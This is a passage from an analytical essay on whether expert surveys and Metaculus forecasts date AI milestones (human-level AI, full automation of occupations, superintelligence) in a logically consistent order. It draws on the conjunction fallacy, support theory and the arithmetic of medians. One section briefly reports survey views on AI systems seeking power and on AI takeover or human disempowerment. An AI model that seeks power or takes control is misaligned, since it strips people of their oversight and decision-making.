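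However, the narrow tasks probably didn't cause the gap. According to Grace, the 2016 survey asked about HLMI on its own, and the gap that year was 77 years. AI Impacts changed the order of some questions in 2023, but both groups must have received narrow tasks in that round. Grace and colleagues report about 250 answers for each of 39 tasks, with four tasks per person, so roughly 2,440 people dated narrow tasks. Only 2,752 people answered any question about milestones, and at least 774 of them were in the FAOL group, so at least 460 or so of the FAOL group dated narrow tasks too. Easy examples could have made the two groups' answers differ only if one group saw them before the main question and the other saw them after it.

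The list of occupations could still have influenced the answers for FAOL, but it doesn't explain the late date for surgery. If the occupations appeared in the order in which Grace and colleagues list them, respondents had dated only truck driver before surgeon. Anchoring on the 12 years for truck driver should have made the date for surgeon earlier, yet it was later than the date for HLMI. At least some of the difference between tasks and occupations therefore existed before respondents had worked through the list.

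If the examples cause the inconsistency, it is real, because they don't change what FAOL means. But the HLMI date isn't necessarily the sounder one, since someone who has just thought about the hardest jobs may have a better idea of what "all" includes.

### The conjunction fallacy

In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman surveyed 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension alone. Their 1983 paper *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*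 reported the experiment and named this error the conjunction fallacy. Their explanation is that people judge how coherent a story is. An invasion gives a reason for breaking off relations, which makes the longer story easier to believe.

The design closely resembles the AI survey's. Both split professionals into separate groups and had each group judge one of two nested events. If HLMI entails FAOL, AI researchers also gave the more demanding event the higher probability.

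However, the mechanism fits badly, because "every task" is no more detailed than "all occupations". If anything, the FAOL question is more concrete, because it comes just after mentions of surgeons and truck drivers. That concrete detail should have raised its probability instead of lowering it.

The fit improves if one looks at the chance that a milestone has *not* arrived. In the same paper, students put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, but the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood at 3.1%. The specific disaster seemed likelier than the general one that includes it. In the AI survey, "machines still can't replace surgeons in 2047" is a specific way for HLMI not to have arrived, provided that surgery counts as a task. It is easier to picture than "some task is still left". Respondents made the same mistake as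 with the flood, putting the chance of the first above 50% and the second at 50%.

On this reading, the fallacy pushes dates for occupations later and leaves the date for HLMI too early. This confirms the inconsistency only for people who regard surgery as a task, since the others made no mistake.

### Support theory

Tversky and Derek Koehler generalized such findings in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. If A and B are descriptions of two rival possibilities, the judged probability of A is

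P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

where s, the support, is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. Suppose that A₁ and A₂ are the parts that make up A. The theory then assumes that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

because naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked. In one of their experiments, Stanford students put the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes at 58%. Separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes came to 22%, 18% and 33%, or 73% in total.

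Listing occupations lowers the probability of FAOL. FAOL needs every occupation to be automatable, so each occupation listed is another way it could fall short, rather than another way to reach it. FAOL has not arrived by 2043 if machines can't yet replace surgeons, or AI researchers, or whatever job the respondent named as one of the last. Listing these possibilities separately increases the support for "not yet". The narrow tasks could also lower the probability of HLMI if respondents saw them first, but most of them are unlikely to be the last task automated, and nobody in the HLMI group had to think of a last task.

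So support theory predicts the right direction, but it is less clear that the effect is large enough. Tversky and Koehler compared an estimate for a whole with the sum of separate estimates for its parts. In the survey, people gave one estimate for the whole after dating some of the parts in earlier questions, and thinking about the parts should have a weaker effect than adding them up. Like the conjunction fallacy, support theory does not remove the inconsistency, since the list adds nothing to the definition of FAOL.

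### Opinions formed on the spot

Wording and examples most influence people who have no settled view. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, argues that this describes most AI researchers. Many build vision programs or robot arms and may never have considered when machines will do everything. He compares them to respondents in a 2010 poll, who were more likely to support letting "gays" serve in the military than letting "homosexuals" serve. People knew the two words meant the same thing, but those without a firm opinion made one up as they answered, and the friendlier word made it slightly more favorable.

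There is good evidence that many respondents were improvising. Only 7.6% told Grace and colleagues that they had previously thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. In 2022, researchers predicted that a machine would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although all three judges Alexander consulted agreed that a program had reached that level in 2019. Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years for how it sounds. They might choose thirty years, for instance, to suggest that a problem is hard but not hopeless. The typical FAOL answers of 40, 70 and 100 years look as if they were chosen this way.

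Improvised answers explain why a gap is possible, but not why occupations get the later date. The gap is also bigger than one would expect from a nudge, and Alexander himself calls the difference between 45 and 122 years in the 2016 results "more than a push". His account therefore needs one of the other explanations to show why the gap runs in this direction. If his account is right, the inconsistency is real but is weak evidence of what researchers believe, because most of them had no belief about either date until somebody asked.

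This can be checked using the individual answers that AI Impacts has published. People who have thought hard about the subject should show a smaller gap than people who haven't. No one seems to have published this comparison.

### Reluctance to imagine a takeover

Growiec suggests that the many researchers who think of AI as a tool that people control may push FAOL into the distant future because they would rather not admit that AI could take over. Full automation amounts to AI taking over because doing all the work includes making all the decisions, in companies and in politics.

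This fits one result from the survey by Grace and colleagues, which asked about eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median below an even chance. But the researchers surveyed did not avoid the subject elsewhere. When asked about humans losing control of AI, 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

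The bigger difficulty is that the argument applies equally to HLMI. "Every task" includes governing a country, so reluctance should delay both milestones. The argument explains the gap only if respondents thought of presidents and chief executives when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. They named management among the last occupations to be automated only about half as often as computing and mathematics, so they don't seem to have been thinking mainly of people in charge. If Growiec is right about the motive, the forecasts are still inconsistent, and people who put the risk of extinction near zero should give the latest dates for FAOL.

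### Dates that nobody gave

Part of the 69 years comes from extrapolation, since for people in the fixed-years format the gamma curves supplied everything after 2073.

The typical FAOL answers in this format were 0%, 2% and 10% for 10, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve fitted to these three points reaches 50% roughly 150 years after the survey. Changing the last answer from 10% to 15%, a difference few people could defend either way, shortens that to roughly 100 years. The HLMI date is much less sensitive to such small changes, because the typical respondent in the same format gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, which is inside the range the question covered.

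Extrapolation can widen or narrow the gap in years, but the gap also appears in the raw answers, so extrapolation didn't create it. Extrapolation may understate the gap, because the curves assign an FAOL date even for respondents who think FAOL may never happen.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

Heninger proposes asking the same people both questions. If they read "task" narrowly, they should still give different dates when they see both definitions, and should be able to say what machines will still be unable to do after HLMI. If they had improvised, or the list of occupations had swayed them, many would probably move their dates closer together once they noticed the connection. Half of the group should get the questions in reverse order, to show how much the first answer influences the second.

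His other test can use the existing survey data. Each respondent got four of the 39 tasks at random, so an analyst can check whether people who got hard ones gave later dates for HLMI. Six of the tasks had a median date more than ten years away. About half of the HLMI group would have seen at least one of these six, which splits the group into two halves of about 850 people each, enough to detect a difference of several percentage points. A clear difference would show that people base their idea of "every task" on the examples. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because respondents may have seen the tasks after the HLMI question.

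Neither test isolates the effect of the list of occupations, since everyone in the FAOL group saw the same four. To isolate it, the survey would have to ask some people about FAOL without the list, and others about HLMI after showing them the list. Defining "task" more fully might also help, though Heninger expects most respondents wouldn't read the longer definition carefully. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical from round to round to keep the results comparable, so the 2024 results, when they appear, are more likely to show the gap again than to explain it.

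## Do surveys date superintelligence after human-level AI, and harder milestones after easier ones?

Most surveys that mention superintelligence ask how soon it would follow human-level AI, not when it will arrive. Metaculus also uses gap questions like this. No answer to them can put superintelligence before human-level AI, so the correct order is no evidence of how carefully respondents thought. Respondents can get the order wrong only if they date each milestone separately.

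### Questions that fix the order in advance

The best-known example is the survey by Müller and Bostrom, who collected 170 responses in 2012 and 2013. They first asked for dates for HLMI, which they defined as covering only most professions. Their version is better called "human-level AI", which distinguishes it from the AI Impacts milestone. They then asked respondents to assume that human-level AI would exist at some point, and to give the chance that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than every human in most professions, would exist within 2 years of it and within 30 years.

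The responses came from four groups, and all the figures below are medians:

| Group | Responses | 50% chance of human-level AI by | Superintelligence within 2 years | Superintelligence within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
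| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

Müller and Bostrom write in their abstract that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level AI. That fits the bottom row, but 42% of the responses came from people who had attended conferences on AGI, and they were far more confident than the rest. The most-cited authors gave superintelligence at most a 50% chance of arriving within those 30 years. Across all responses, the mean probabilities were also less extreme than the medians, at 19% for arrival within 2 years and 62% within 30.

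Someone who expected superintelligence to arrive before human-level AI would have had to answer 100% for both 2 years and 30 years, as would someone who expected it to follow the next day. This loses little information for these two milestones, because this kind of superintelligence almost entails human-level AI. The only incoherent answer the question allows is a lower chance for 30 years than for 2.

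The same design can impose an order that the definitions don't guarantee. METR (2025), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot with eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events. It asked them to suppose that AI matched top human researchers at various AI research tasks by 2027, and to estimate the chance that AI progress would then become more than three times as fast. But progress could also triple in speed before AI matched those researchers, for instance because AI took over the routine work of every laboratory, and a forecaster who expected this had no way to say so in answering the question.

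Grace and colleagues likewise asked about the time after HLMI, which they define much more strictly. In both 2022 and 2023, the median chance of AI vastly better than humans was 10% within 2 years of HLMI and 60% within 30. The 30-year figure had been 50% in 2016. The medians for a dramatic acceleration of technological progress worldwide were higher, at 20% within 2 years and 80% within 30. These answers are compatible, because a very large number of machines only slightly better than people might be enough to speed up technology without superintelligence.

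### From a gap to a date

Adding the medians of the two kinds of answer gives a rough implied date for superintelligence. The 2023 aggregate forecast gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. If the chance of superintelligence rises in a straight line from 10% two years after HLMI to 60% after 30 years, it passes 50% after about 24 years, which suggests 2071.

But medians don't add up reliably, just as they don't subtract reliably. The sound method is to go through the possible dates for HLMI and see how much time each one leaves:

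P(superintelligence by t) = sum over all years s of P(HLMI in year s) × G(t − s)

Here G(x) is the chance that superintelligence follows within x years. Take an invented forecaster who thinks HLMI equally likely to arrive in 2027, 2035, 2047, 2075 or 2150. This person's cumulative forecast reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, as the survey's did. Suppose also that the straight line for G continues at the same slope until it reaches 100%, after about 52 years. By 2077 the chances are:

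| HLMI arrives in | Years left until 2077 | Chance of superintelligence by 2077 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50 | 96% |
| 2035 | 42 | 81% |
| 2047 | 30 | 60% |
| 2075 | 2 | 10% |
| 2150 | None | 0% |
| Average of the five | | 49% |

The median year for superintelligence is therefore 2078. The chance of superintelligence by 2071, the date from the shortcut, is only 41%. The shortcut gives too early a date because the late dates for HLMI are much further from 2047 than the early ones.

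The result also depends heavily on the chance that superintelligence arrives more than 30 years after HLMI, which neither survey covered. If the forecaster thinks superintelligence will follow within 30 years or not at all, the chance by 2077 falls to 38%, and the chance by 2105 is only 48%. It doesn't reach 50% until 2152, two years after the last possible date for HLMI. The same answers about 2 and 30 years are therefore compatible with a 50% chance by 2078 or not until 2152.

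The calculation also has the weakness of using the same gap for every HLMI date. If HLMI arrives as early as 2027, AI is presumably advancing fast, and superintelligence might follow sooner than it would if slower progress delayed HLMI until 2075. The surveys collected only one set of answers about the gap, not separate answers for different HLMI dates.

Even when superintelligence is dated after HLMI, it can still be out of order with other milestones. The straight line puts superintelligence in 2078, 38 years before the survey's median for FAOL. Yet machines vastly better than people at all professions could automate every occupation, unless they cost too much. The straight line therefore makes the typical answers about HLMI and the gap conflict with the typical answers about occupations. If the chance instead stops rising after 30 years, superintelligence comes after FAOL and the medians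 don't conflict.

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) describes a March 2016 survey that asked about superintelligence directly. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when AI would be much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never". Etzioni didn't ask them about human-level AI, so we can't check whether they expected it before superintelligence.

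Their answers fit those of Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors, who gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2050 and superintelligence a 50% chance within 30 years after that. Anyone with those views would give superintelligence only a small chance by 2041, the end of Etzioni's second period. But "more than 25 years" covers any date after 2041, so it fits many other views too.

### Four milestones in 2009

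Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, report a survey that left respondents free to choose the order. In March 2009 they asked 21 participants in a conference on AGI to date four achievements:

- passing the Turing test, by conversing well enough to pass for a human
- solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil
- doing Nobel-quality science
- going beyond the human level to superhuman intelligence

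Each participant could date all four, so the team could compare one person's answers.

Every expert placed superhuman intelligence last or tied for last. The wording may have contributed, since "beyond the human level" implies that this milestone comes after human-level AI. But logic doesn't require superhuman intelligence to come after the Turing test, because a machine could surpass every scientist and engineer and still be poor at impersonating a person.

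The experts disagreed about the order of the other three milestones. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal article on the survey, lists the ordering of milestones among the matters on which experts strongly disagreed. This disagreement isn't visible in the 50% dates that Müller and Bostrom quote from the survey, which form a neat sequence of third grade in 2030, the Turing test in 2040 and Nobel-quality science in 2045.

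The experts had reasons for ordering the milestones in less obvious ways. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine has to hide its superior abilities to pass for human. Another said the test requires the same kinds of intelligence as the science, plus the ability to fake human irrationality and emotion. A third thought better language processing might let a program pass a third-grade exam without giving it a child's intelligence.

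All of these orders are coherent if the Turing test is an ordinary conversation, because none of the three milestones then entails another. For example, the protein program AlphaFold earned its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but it can't take an exam for nine-year-olds.

However, AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* points out that people use "Turing test" to mean several different things. When participants asked which version was meant, the survey team encouraged them to think of an hour-long conversation instead of a five-minute one, which a chatbot might get through with tricks. Müller and Bostrom attribute to the team the much stronger view that the test captures all intelligent human behavior and nothing else. On that view, a judge could set the third-grade exam during the conversation, so passing the test would entail passing the exam, and it would be incoherent to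 date the exam later. We can't tell whether an expert who did so held an unusual opinion or made a mistake without knowing which test the expert had in mind.

The dates deserve little weight, since there were only 21 participants and people who attend a conference on AGI are likely to be optimistic about it. The participants' reasons deserve more, because they show that specialists can reverse an order that looks obvious to outsiders and still be consistent.

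### Growing shares of human tasks

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, used nested milestones. In 2018 they surveyed people at three AI conferences and received 164 complete responses. The milestones were based on the share of all tasks people are currently paid to do that AI could do at least as well as a typical human. Three milestones required AI systems collectively to be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of these tasks. Two more required a single, broadly capable system to be able to do 90% and 99% of them.

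The ordering constraints here are strict. AI that can do 99% of the tasks can also do 90% of them, and whatever one system can do, AI systems can do collectively. The typical answers, in years from 2018, satisfy every constraint:

| Milestone | Median wait for a 10% chance | Median wait for a 50% chance | Median wait for a 90% chance | Mean wait for a 50% chance | Mean wait for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
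| 50% of tasks, collectively | 5 | 10 | 28.5 | 22 | 75 |
| 90% of tasks, collectively | 10 | 25 | 50 | 65 | 184 |
| 90% of tasks, one system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 | 61 | 146 |
| 99% of tasks, collectively | 25 | 50 | 99 | 78 | 175 |
| 99% of tasks, one system | 30 | 50 | 100 | 106 | 219 |

Mean forecasts put some harder milestones before easier ones. On average, respondents placed the date at which AI systems have a 50% chance of collectively doing 90% of tasks 65 years away, but placed it 61 years away for a single system, which is harder to achieve. For a 90% chance, the reversal grows to 38 years, and the collective milestone for 90% of tasks also comes 9 years after the one for 99%.

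If everyone had answered every question coherently, the means would also be in order, provided they all covered the same people. They don't, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated any wait of more than 5,000 years as "never" and left it out of the calculations. Fifteen people gave such an answer for each of the two 99% milestones, eight for 90% with one system, six for 90% collectively and five for 50%.

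Someone could consistently expect AI to be able to do 90% of tasks in 2,000 years and 99% of them never. The 2,000 years would count toward the easier milestone's mean, but the "never" would be left out of the harder one's. With about 150 answers per milestone, this one person would add roughly 13 years to the easier milestone's mean, which is more than the 9-year reversal. About two people could produce the 38-year reversal if each answered nearly 3,000 years for AI systems collectively and "never" for a single system. This explanation is plausible because two more people answered "never" for the single system than for the systems collectively. The reversed means are therefore not evidence that anyone's answers were inconsistent. The medians are a better guide because a few missing answers hardly change them.

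However, the medians don't prove that every respondent was coherent, and the survey's layout made coherence easy. Questions about the same share of tasks appeared on one page, and the pages went up from 50% to 99%. A person who has just typed 25 years for 90% of tasks is unlikely to type less for 99%. Researchers can evidently keep milestones in order when they are shown the connection, but nobody in the AI Impacts survey saw HLMI and FAOL side by side like this.

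The last few tasks can also add decades to a forecast. The typical respondent expected AI to need 25 years to do 90% of tasks and another 25 to do the next 9%.

### An easier milestone with the same date

By late 2019, the gap between forecasts for "almost all" tasks and forecasts for "all" tasks seemed to have disappeared. *Forecasting AI Progress* asked researchers when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. It compared their answers with those from the 2016 AI Impacts survey, which had asked about every task. It also asked people who had taken part in 2016 the "every task" question again, and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers.

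| Respondents | Asked in | Milestone | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 sample | 2016 | Every task | 2058 |
| New sample | 2019 | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| Panel of 49 from the 2016 sample | 2016 | Every task | 2062 |
| The same panel | 2019 | Every task | 2076 |

HLMI entails the easier milestone, so it should not come first, but its date is 2058 and the easier milestone's is 2060. This two-year gap is smaller than the three-year difference between two methods of combining the forecasts. The 2058 date comes from combining the median parameters of the fitted curves. When Grace and colleagues instead averaged the curves from the same survey, they got 2061, which would put the milestones in the right order.

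The dates may be so close because researchers paid little attention to the difference between 90% of tasks and all of them. Another possible explanation is that researchers became more pessimistic between 2016 and 2019, which would have canceled out the effect of the easier definition.

The panel offers some support for the second answer. Its members had moved their date for AI that can do every task 14 years later. They weren't quite typical of the whole sample, and in 2016 their combined date had been 4 years later than the sample's. Only 14% of them had been undergraduates in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't take part again, and researchers who studied in Asia tend to give earlier dates. If the rest of the sample had moved its date as much as the panel did, its 2019 date for every task would have been about 2072, which is 12 years after the date for the easier milestone and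 so in the right order.

Forty-nine people is a small sample for this conclusion, and the panel's shift was not statistically significant. Other answers are also evidence against a general turn to pessimism. In 2019, researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, while those surveyed in 2016 had said 2059.

*Forecasting AI Progress* presents 2058 and 2060 as a sign that expert opinion was stable. The dates show stability only if respondents treated the two definitions as equivalent. If they noticed that the new milestone was easier, a nearly unchanged date means they had come to expect slower progress. The team could have tested this by giving a random half of the new sample the old definition.

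Without random assignment, the choice of respondents can matter far more than the choice of milestone. In early 2017, Walsh put Müller and Bostrom's definition of human-level AI to 200 authors from two AI conferences. Their median forecast was 2061, 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's. Walsh also surveyed readers of an online article about a poker-playing program, and their median was 2039. The two surveys about 90% of tasks differ by a similar amount, as one gives 2043 (25 years from 2018) and the other gives 2060.

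AI researchers in Walsh's survey gave a median date of 2061 for machines that can do most professions, the same year that researchers in the 2016 AI Impacts survey gave for HLMI. The tie doesn't violate the ordering constraint, but few people would argue that both milestones will arrive in the same year. It most likely reflects who answered each survey and how the teams calculated the medians.

### The 2026 expert panel

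The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks the same AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters about the future of AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) summarizes the round that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. That round included a demanding definition of AGI, under which a commercially available system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as human labor.

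The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The experts also gave dates on the assumption that this happens, and the median was 2050. This is a conditional median, so the unconditional chances are only 80% as high:

| Year | Chance by then if it happens before 2100 | Unconditional chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
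| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The unconditional forecast reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. Since 62.5% is halfway between the last two rows, the unconditional median is about 2057. This estimate is rough, because the 80% and the three dates are separate medians and may come from different people. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2047, so their unconditional median must be later than 2047.

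The correction matters for any comparison with HLMI, whose median of 2047 in the 2023 survey was unconditional. The panel's AGI is easier than HLMI in most respects, because it needs no physical skills, may fail at a tenth of the tasks and may cost more than people do. Yet experts in 2026 dated it about ten years later than researchers in 2023 had dated HLMI. Without the correction, the difference would appear to be only three years. The forecasts don't violate the logical ordering, because different people made them and because HLMI doesn't strictly entail the panel's AGI, which has to beat a 90th-percentile professional and be on sale.

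The panel gave an easier milestone an earlier date. The median expert gave AI an even chance by 2030 of succeeding 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The superforecasters said 2028. Each group's date is roughly two decades before its conditional date for AGI. This order is expected but not logically required, because an AGI by this definition could fail at some software tasks.

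The forecast date for the software tasks may be too late. Experts expected the longest tasks that AI could do at this success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If the easier milestone arrives sooner than expected, the two milestones will still be in order, with a longer gap between them.

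The panelists also dated a "rapid AI progress" scenario, though the Forecasting Research Institute's summary doesn't give the date. Because the same people dated AGI, their individual answers could show whether they date the more dramatic milestone later. But dating the scenario before AGI would be incoherent only if the scenario guaranteed AGI, and a scenario can include spectacular feats in science and software without requiring AI to do 90% of the tasks in every office job.

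The panel's AGI dates all refer to when panelists will agree that AGI has been achieved, which may be later than when it is achieved. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2045, followed by five years of argument about whether it meets the definition, should answer 2050. Agreement could also come too early, if an impressive system persuades most panelists before it meets the definition.

When a majority of panelists decides whether a milestone has arrived, the ordering constraints still hold if each panelist is coherent. A coherent panelist who agrees that the stronger milestone has arrived must also agree that the weaker one has, so a majority for the stronger milestone is also a majority for the weaker one. If panelists judge by overall impression instead of the definitions, a majority could recognize the stronger milestone first, and a forecaster who expects this could coherently give it the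 earlier date.

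## Do Metaculus's linked AGI questions agree with one another?

Metaculus has one question on the date of "weakly general AI", another on the date of "general AI", and a third on how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence. Unlike respondents in the AI Impacts survey, Metaculus users can answer all three and revise any answer that conflicts with the others. Even so, people have been pointing out apparent contradictions for years.

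### Weakly general AI and general AI

Both dated questions opened in 2020. The Metaculus user Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, set a list of tests that a typical college-educated person could pass. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) has a harder list. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* quotes both:

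| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably passes one of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots | Passes a two-hour test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language | Scores 90% on Winograd problems, which require working out what a pronoun refers to | No requirement |
| Mathematics | Reaches the 75th percentile of students on the SAT, a US college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | No separate requirement |
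| Games | Explores all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | No requirement |
| Robotics | No requirement | Assembles a detailed model Ferrari from instructions |
| Expert knowledge | No requirement | Averages 90% on a large set of exam questions from many fields |
| Programming | No requirement | Solves 90% of a set of interview-level problems with its first answer |

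For each milestone, a single system has to pass every test in its column. General AI doesn't entail weakly general AI, even though it sounds like the stronger milestone, because it leaves out three of the four easier tests. A system that passes a two-hour test with hostile judges could probably pass the pronoun test too. But it might fail the mathematics test, as many people would, and nothing in the right-hand column requires learning a video game quickly.

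A change in the criteria has weakened the connection further. General AI used to require at least 75% in every subject of the expert-knowledge test, as well as the 90% average. By February 26, 2026, only the average was required, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. Several of the test's 57 subjects are mathematical, so a system can now do badly in those and still qualify.

If the order does reverse, the cause will probably be how systems are tested and documented rather than what they can do. AI laboratories train on enormous amounts of text and seldom reveal exactly what it contains, so it may be impossible to show that a system has seen fewer than ten SAT exams. Laboratories also gain little by testing their best models on Montezuma's Revenge. Someone could therefore announce a system that meets the criteria for general AI before anyone has demonstrated one that meets the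 easier list. A forecaster who expects this can coherently put general AI first. Most forecasters don't, and the median date for general AI has consistently been years later than the one for the easier list.

### Where the gap question starts and ends

The gap question, Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), opened on December 30, 2021. It has its own definition of superintelligence, which Grilo (2025) quotes in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*. The AI must be able to do any task humans could do in 2021 at least as well as "the best humans in their domain". It may design other machines for some tasks, such as one robot to play professional football and another to perform brain surgery. A task also counts if the AI can learn to do it within a week.

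The gap question counts months from the arrival of weak AGI, as defined in Anthony's question. In January 2026 a commenter on Grilo's post objected that this makes the gap question ill-defined too, since nobody can count months from an event whose date is in dispute.

This kind of superintelligence comes close to entailing general AI. People can hold a two-hour conversation, build a model car and solve programming problems, so a machine that matches the best of them at everything should pass those tests. The entailment is not quite complete, because general AI has to be "a single unified software system", whereas the superintelligence may spread its abilities over several machines. The general AI question also requires a public announcement, and a laboratory could create a superintelligence without announcing it.

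Anyone who thinks these loopholes are unimportant must expect superintelligence no earlier than general AI. The wait from weak AGI to superintelligence is then at least as long, in every scenario, as the wait from weak AGI to general AI. So a coherent forecaster's median wait from weak AGI to general AI can't exceed the median answer to the gap question.

### Fifty-seven months against twenty-six

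*Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* compared the three forecasts. The community predicted weakly general AI by April 14, 2026 and general AI by January 26, 2031, about 57 months later. But it predicted only 25.82 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence. Forecasters seemed to expect superintelligence to take less than half as long as general AI, which is much easier to achieve.

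These figures probably date from 2023 or early 2024. At the end of October 2022, the medians for the two dated questions were still 2028 and 2040. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, apparently from mid-2023, gives January 2026 for weak AGI, close to the date in the post. By November 2024, the community had pushed its weak AGI forecast out to October 2027.

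The gap question borrows its definition of weak AGI, but its endpoint is more demanding than the general AI question's. The post's author thought those two questions defined strong AI the same way, and was unsure about the definition of weak AGI. The difference in endpoints makes the conflict worse, because forecasters expect a shorter wait for the harder achievement.

An earlier complaint, from a forum discussion probably held around the turn of 2022–23, involved a much larger discrepancy. A reader couldn't understand why general AI was forecast for 2038, 11 years after weak AGI, if superintelligence would arrive about 10 months after the first AGI. Someone replied that Metaculus's forecasts were inconsistent and that people had pointed this out at least twice before, without effect.

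### The forecasts since then

The most recent Metaculus forecasts were made between July and October 2026. Neither dated question had resolved, and the gap question was still open.

| Forecasts from | Weakly general AI | General AI | Time between the two dates | Weak AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the turn of 2022–23 | About 2027 | 2038 | 11 years | About 10 months |
| 2023 or early 2024 | April 2026 | January 2031 | 57 months | 25.8 months |
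| November 2024 (general AI: early 2025) | October 2027 | April 2030 | 30 months | 42.2 months |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 68 months | 32.8 months |
| July to October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 38 months | 28.1 months |

The apparent conflict disappeared for a while around the start of 2025, when the forecast wait for superintelligence was a year longer than the time between the forecast dates for weak AGI and general AI. It had returned by July 2025. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* gives that month's medians as 2027 for weak AGI and 2033 for general AI, while the forecast wait for superintelligence was about 30 months in mid-2025. In the latest figures, the wait and the time between the two dates differ by 10 months, down from 35 in October 2025.

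### How much the arithmetic of medians explains

A commenter on the forum post pointed out that subtracting medians is unreliable. The figures could therefore be compatible, but this point doesn't establish whether they are.

A better check is to work out what the gap question implies about the date of superintelligence, and compare that with the forecast for general AI. The latest forecasts give enough detail, since Metaculus publishes the 25% and 75% points along with the median:

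| | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | September 23, 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 1, 2029 |
| General AI | March 26, 2028 | November 8, 2030 | October 2036 |
| Months from weak AGI to superintelligence | 8.45 | 28.1 | 117 |

Simply adding 28.1 months to the median for weak AGI puts superintelligence in January 2030, 10 months before general AI. But suppose that weak AGI is equally likely to arrive on four dates, one in each quarter of the community's forecast, and that the wait for superintelligence doesn't depend on which one it is. Reading the chances off straight lines between the published points gives:

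| Weak AGI arrives in | Months left until November 2030 | Chance of superintelligence by then |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 51 | 56% |
| March 2027 | 44 | 54% |
| August 2028 | 27 | 49% |
| 2033 | None | 0% |
| Average of the four | | 40% |

Superintelligence has a 40% chance of arriving by the date when general AI reaches 50%. The same calculation gives superintelligence about 17% by March 2028, when general AI reaches 25%, and about 68% by October 2036, when general AI reaches 75%, so the latest forecasts show no visible ordering violation. The shortcut gave the wrong answer because the gap forecast has a long tail. Forecasters think superintelligence may well follow within a year or two, but they also give it a 25% chance of taking almost a decade or more.

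The October 2025 forecasts also pass, but more narrowly, with superintelligence at about 45% when general AI reaches 50%. For the 57-month case, the post gives only medians. If the curves had the same shape then as in 2026, superintelligence would have had about a 45% chance by January 2031, again below 50%. The best-known example of inconsistent forecasts on Metaculus may therefore be consistent.

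The older complaint assumes that the 10-month median wait for superintelligence ran from weak AGI, as in the gap question. If it ran from general AI, the two forecasts never conflicted. If it ran from weak AGI, then with curves of the same shape, superintelligence would have had at least a 75% chance by 2038, while general AI had only a 50% chance. A much wider forecast for weak AGI would shrink this excess but probably not remove it. Even if a quarter of the probability for weak AGI lay after 2038 and the rest before about 2034, superintelligence would still have had about a 56% chance by 2038.

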